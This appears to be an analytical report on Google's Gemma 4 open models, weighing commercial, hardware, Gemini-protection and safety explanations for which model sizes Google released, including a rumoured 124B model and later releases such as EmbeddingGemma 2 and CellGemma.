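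2. Google makes the model free. The chatbot now costs $700, so the shop builds it and rents a machine.
3. One shop in four rents from Google, which makes a profit of $150 on each. Every new chatbot therefore earns Google $37.50 on average.
4. Some shops were already paying for Gemini, at a profit to Google of $300 each, and now switch to Gemma. Google loses the $300 and gets back $37.50 on average, a net loss of $262.50.

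Google comes out ahead if the free model leads to more than seven new chatbots for every Gemini customer who switches.

A Gemini customer that leaves for Qwen, which is also free, costs Google $300 whether or not Gemma exists. If that customer switches to Gemma instead, Google at least has a chance of renting it a machine. As free rivals improve, Google therefore loses less by releasing a good model of its own.

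More Gemini customers would be tempted to switch to a larger Gemma, but more people would also rent machines to run it, because they couldn't run it at home. Someone who runs E2B on a Raspberry Pi pays Google Cloud nothing. If Google cared only about renting out machines, it would probably have released a model much larger than 31B.

Google took the same approach earlier with Kubernetes, a program for managing software across many machines. It gave the program away and sells a service called Google Kubernetes Engine to people who want help running it. That service is now one of the ways to run Gemma.

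### Gemini Nano 4 on Android phones

Google's open and closed models are closest on phones, since the Gemma models E2B and E4B are the basis of Gemini Nano 4. In *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, Chou and Chang (2026) promised phones with Gemini Nano 4 later in 2026. Until then, developers could test both Gemma models through AICore, the part of Android that runs AI models for apps.

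A calendar app could use such a model to work out when to send a reminder ten hours before a concert. The phone does the calculation, so neither the app's developer nor Google pays for a server. If many apps do this, people have another reason to buy a phone that runs the model well. Google says the new model is up to four times faster than earlier versions and uses up to 60% less battery.

Google does not release all of this work. Chou and Chang promise additional performance improvements in Gemini Nano 4, so the open models are only the base of the finished product. Releasing them gets Google developers who find problems early.

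Releasing E2B's weights also gives up little secrecy, because a determined person could probably copy a model that sits on millions of phones. That doesn't apply to 31B, which doesn't fit on a phone, so Google must have had another reason to release it.

### Google Cloud and Google's chips

The larger models have a clearer connection to Google Cloud. Seroter (2026), in *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*, lists several ways to pay Google for running a free model:

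- On Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI developers, a customer rents machines to run or fine-tune Gemma.
- Cloud Run offers a 96 GB Nvidia card, large enough for 31B.
- Google Kubernetes Engine suits teams that want to manage many machines themselves.
- Sovereign Cloud is for governments and regulated companies. It includes S3NS in France and equipment that runs on the customer's premises without an outside connection.

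Google also planned to run 26B-A4B itself and let customers send it requests, much as they do with Gemini. The model is a mixture of experts, which suits this kind of shared use.

Seroter promises these customers "complete control over their data, infrastructure, and models". This overstates their control over infrastructure, since Google owns the machines, but they can move the model elsewhere.

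The link to Google's own chips, the TPUs, is weaker. Google supports open tools for training and running the two larger launch models on TPUs. A company that adapts its software to TPUs would have some work to do before it could move to a cloud that offers only Nvidia chips. But Google said in the launch post that it had also optimised Gemma for Nvidia and AMD hardware, which it would hardly have done if its main aim were to lock in customers. Google also earns money from renting out Nvidia cards, so TPU sales look like a side benefit.

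It is hard to tell how well any of this works. Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* on 20 August that Gemma had passed one billion downloads. Google had counted 400 million at Gemma 4's launch, so Gemma added about 600 million in 140 days, or 4.3 million a day, compared with an average of roughly half a million a day before the launch. Downloads are a poor guide to use and a worse one to revenue, since only Google knows how many led to a cloud contract.

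### The missing 124B model

Some people suspect that Google limits Gemma's size to protect Gemini, largely because a mention of a 124B mixture-of-experts model disappeared from Jeff Dean's launch-day post. In the Reddit thread *Will Gemma 4 124B MoE open as well?*, the user cgs019283 wondered whether Dean had removed the mention because the model beat Gemini 3 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper closed models. That would be a good commercial reason to withhold the model, but cgs019283 was only guessing, and Google has published no scores for such a model.

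A Hugging Face user claimed that Google's press team called the number a typo and that Hugging Face staff were steering people who wanted a larger model towards the paid Gemini service. The post gives no source for either claim. "124" seems an unlikely typo for "26", but Dean could have worked from an old draft or an abandoned plan.

The same user argued, unconvincingly, that 26B-A4B must be a cut-down version of the 124B model. The user reasoned that dividing 26 billion parameters among 128 experts leaves each one too small, while 128 experts of normal size would total 124 billion. But designers can choose small experts deliberately, and one can reach any total by assuming a suitable expert size. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* also lists 26B-A4B's pre-training alongside that of the other models and does not indicate that Google trimmed it from a larger one.

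Google also fails to release models for reasons unrelated to Gemini. In *SignGemma Availability*, Wissam (2025) asked on Google's developer forum what had happened to SignGemma, a sign-language translation model due in late 2025. The reply only suggested watching the release notes. SignGemma is unlikely to take many customers from Gemini, so perhaps it was late or not good enough. The same could be true of a 124B Gemma.

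By early December 2026, Google had not released a larger Gemma 4 or a Gemma 5, and it seems not to have announced either. In late November, Google DeepMind's documentation site, *Google Gemma Open Models*, still presented Gemma 4 as the current generation.

Eight months after Gemma 4's launch, the absence of a Gemma 5 means little. Google waited four months between the first Gemma and the second, more than eight months before the third, and almost thirteen before the fourth. The absence of a larger Gemma 4 is more informative, because Google had time to add a 12B model and several specialised ones.

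### Whether hardware explains the limit

Google says it sized the Gemma 4 models for particular hardware, with the unquantized 31B model meant to fit on a single 80 GB H100. At two bytes per parameter, that chip can hold at most 40 billion parameters. A 124B model would need 248 GB, or four H100s. Google's hardware target therefore explains the 31B limit.

But Google chose that standard, and many users would have preferred another. In the Hacker News discussion, tjwebbnorfolk pointed out that most people don't own an H100. This user was running a 235B Qwen model on two workstation cards and wanted a Gemma of similar size. Another user, coder543, asked for a model with about 200 billion parameters, very few of them active, for small desktop computers with 128 GB of memory. At 4.5 bits per parameter, a 124B Gemma would need about 70 GB, so it would fit on such a desktop or on the single H100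 that Google often mentions.

Others in the discussion wanted a smaller model. WarmWash said that ordinary gaming cards have 16 GB of memory, and NekkoDroid was waiting for a model of 12 to 13 GB. They got roughly what they wanted in June, when Google released the 12B model. Google must have been working on it already, so the comments can't have caused the release. Google has so far not released the larger model that other commenters asked for.

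Hardware therefore explains the sizes Google released, but not why it didn't release a larger one. A 124B Gemma would have served an existing audience and brought Google Cloud more business than E2B can.

### Whether Google is protecting Gemini

Protecting Gemini would explain the gap, because customers of the cheaper Gemini models might switch to a free 124B model and run it with another hosting company. However, withholding the model gives Gemini only limited protection, because free models of similar size were already available when Gemma 4 came out, including gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super and the 122B version of Qwen 3.5. Releasing the 124B model would draw more customers away from Gemini only if it was clearly better than these, or if customers trusted Google more than Alibaba, OpenAI and Nvidia. Both are possible, particularly for companies that avoid Chinese models.

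The Gemini 4 family makes the limit on Gemma harder to explain. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon in October and November 2026 and kept their weights private. Artificial Analysis ranked Neon third among all models, while Gemma 4 31B scored 4 on the same firm's index. If Google only wanted Gemma to stay well behind these models, it now had room to release a much stronger Gemma. It would have less room if it wanted to protect its cheapest Gemini models, because a mid-sized Gemma could take over the simple work they do.

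The theory that Google held back a 124B model to protect Gemini is plausible, and someone at Google very likely considered the effect on Gemini. But the only evidence for the theory is a deleted number and a gap in the range of model sizes. Google may also have wanted to save engineers' time and chips. It trains Gemma on TPUs that it could use for Gemini, and a 124B model might not have seemed worth the delay.

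### Safety and the decision to release

Google can't recall or change a Gemma model after releasing the weights, so it has to find any serious danger beforehand. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says the models went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini. Google's policies cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as instructions for causing real-world harm, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Google filtered the training data and trained the models to follow these policies. It then tested the models without separate safety filters, which is sensible for models that people will download.

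Google reports "minimal" violations at every model size and large improvements over Gemma 3, with few unjustified refusals. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many violations "minimal" means. Its rule is to share models "only when confident that the benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks".

The Financial Times reported in May 2026 that people can remove the safeguards from open models such as Google's and Meta's. A model's low rate of violations is therefore weak evidence that altered versions of it are safe. Once the safeguards are removed, the danger depends mostly on the model's knowledge and capabilities, so Google should consider these as well as the violation rate when deciding whether to release a model.

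On Google DeepMind's podcast in 2024, Demis Hassabis suggested that labs might openly release only models about a year behind the best ones, as Google was more or less doing with Gemma. He said that openness was almost always good but that AI was an exception because people can also use it for harm. He thought open models were fine at the time but could become dangerous in two to four years, or once they acted more independently.

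Gemma 4 fits that description. According to Summify, which summarised a talk by Google's Omar Sanseviero, it matches the abilities of the best closed models from about a year and a half earlier. It came out at the start of the period Hassabis had worried about, and Google advertised it for agents, but its poor results on long agent tasks suggest it isn't yet the kind of system he had in mind.

Safety is a good reason for Google not to publish the weights of Gemini 4, but a weaker reason to withhold a 124B Gemma. Moonshot AI and Z.ai had already released much larger and more capable models, so a criminal would have gained little from the Gemma model. Google may still hold itself to a stricter standard than its competitors, or worry about bad publicity if someone misused one of its models.

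The new licence complicates the safety explanation a little. In 2024 Google defended its custom terms partly as a way to prohibit harmful uses, but it dropped them for Gemma 4. It may have concluded that people willing to break the law would also ignore a licence.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can all be true at once, and Google may weigh them differently for each model. They do lead to different expectations about what it will release next:

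| Explanation | Sizes | Timing | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google wants to sell cloud services and Android phones | Small models for phones, and large ones that people have to rent machines for | Often, and ahead of new phones or cloud services | Permissive, because restrictions put users off |
| Google wants to protect Gemini | Nothing good enough to replace a Gemini model that sells well | After Gemini has moved ahead | Permissive for weak models; limits on rival hosts for strong ones |
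| Google wants to limit misuse | Depends on dangerous abilities, not on parameters | After safety tests, and more easily once similar open models exist | Banned uses, if Google thinks the bans work |
| Google wants models that fit common hardware | Set by the memory of phones, laptops and single cards | When there is a gap to fill | No clear prediction |

The 12B model fits the hardware explanation best, because it filled the gap for laptops. Lacombe and Martins also point its users to Google Cloud, which fits the commercial explanation. The release is little evidence of whether Google is protecting Gemini or limiting misuse. Google had already released the 31B model, which is generally stronger, so neither concern would have been a reason to hold back the 12B.

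EmbeddingGemma 2, released in October, is a better test. It is an embedding model, which turns a sentence, picture, video or sound into a list of 768 numbers rather than writing text. Similar things get similar lists, so a museum could use it to find photographs of ships by typing "a boat in a storm". According to Google's *EmbeddingGemma* page, it runs offline on ordinary computers and has an Apache 2.0 licence.

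*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trained the open model of the same name partly to imitate a closed one, Gemini Embedding 2. Each model converts an item into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the open model to reduce the squared distance between the two lists. For example, if the closed model gives (0.6, 0.8) and the open one gives (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, though real lists are much longer. Later in training, the open model also learns directly from examples of what belongs together.

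The result has 744 million parameters, or 271 million if the user needs only text. Schechter Vera and colleagues call the closed model larger and more powerful. It also came out first. Neowin's *Google releases Gemini Embedding 2 AI model with multimodal support* covered its public preview, which was available by June. So Google sold access to the stronger model for at least four months before giving away the smaller one that had learned from it.

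This order only loosely fits the idea that Google is protecting its paid models. Some customers can now do for free what they used to pay for, so Google evidently accepts some competition with itself. The order also fits the hardware explanation, since the open model is small enough to run on devices without a network connection.

Safety doesn't explain well why Google keeps Gemini Embedding 2 closed. An embedding model produces only lists of numbers, so it can't give anyone instructions for a weapon. Somebody might misuse it to search surveillance footage, but they could do that with the open version too. Google more likely keeps it closed for business reasons, either because it sells access to the model or because the weights might reveal something about how Gemini works.

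Google's newest release, from 1 December, fits the same preference for small models. *CellGemma* (Azizi and Barral, 2026) presents it as a way to help researchers decide which cancer treatments to pursue. Google built it on E4B and trained it on more than 564 million cell states. It reads a list of a cell's most active genes and a description of a treatment, then predicts how the treatment will change the genes' activity. Razzaq reports that it beat a simple average of past effects on all 32 tests, although in the worst case it scored only 0.15 against 0.13, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction.

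CellGemma is a sixth of the size of the 27B model that Google released for similar work a year earlier, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind announces CellGemma for cellular response prediction* (2026). Google says the smaller size lets biologists test many treatments on a single workstation card. CellGemma can't chat, so even a larger version would not have competed with Gemini. A Gemma model's small size is therefore not, by itself, a sign that Google is protecting Gemini from competition.

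None of the releases since June has more than 12 billion parameters, so they don't test the upper limit, as a Gemma of around 120 billion parameters would. If Google released one that was better than the cheap Gemini models it was selling at the time, the protection theory would be hard to defend. The theory would be much more convincing if Google waited until those Gemini models were much better than it, or barred other companies from hosting the new Gemma, as Meta partly does with Muse Spark Open.
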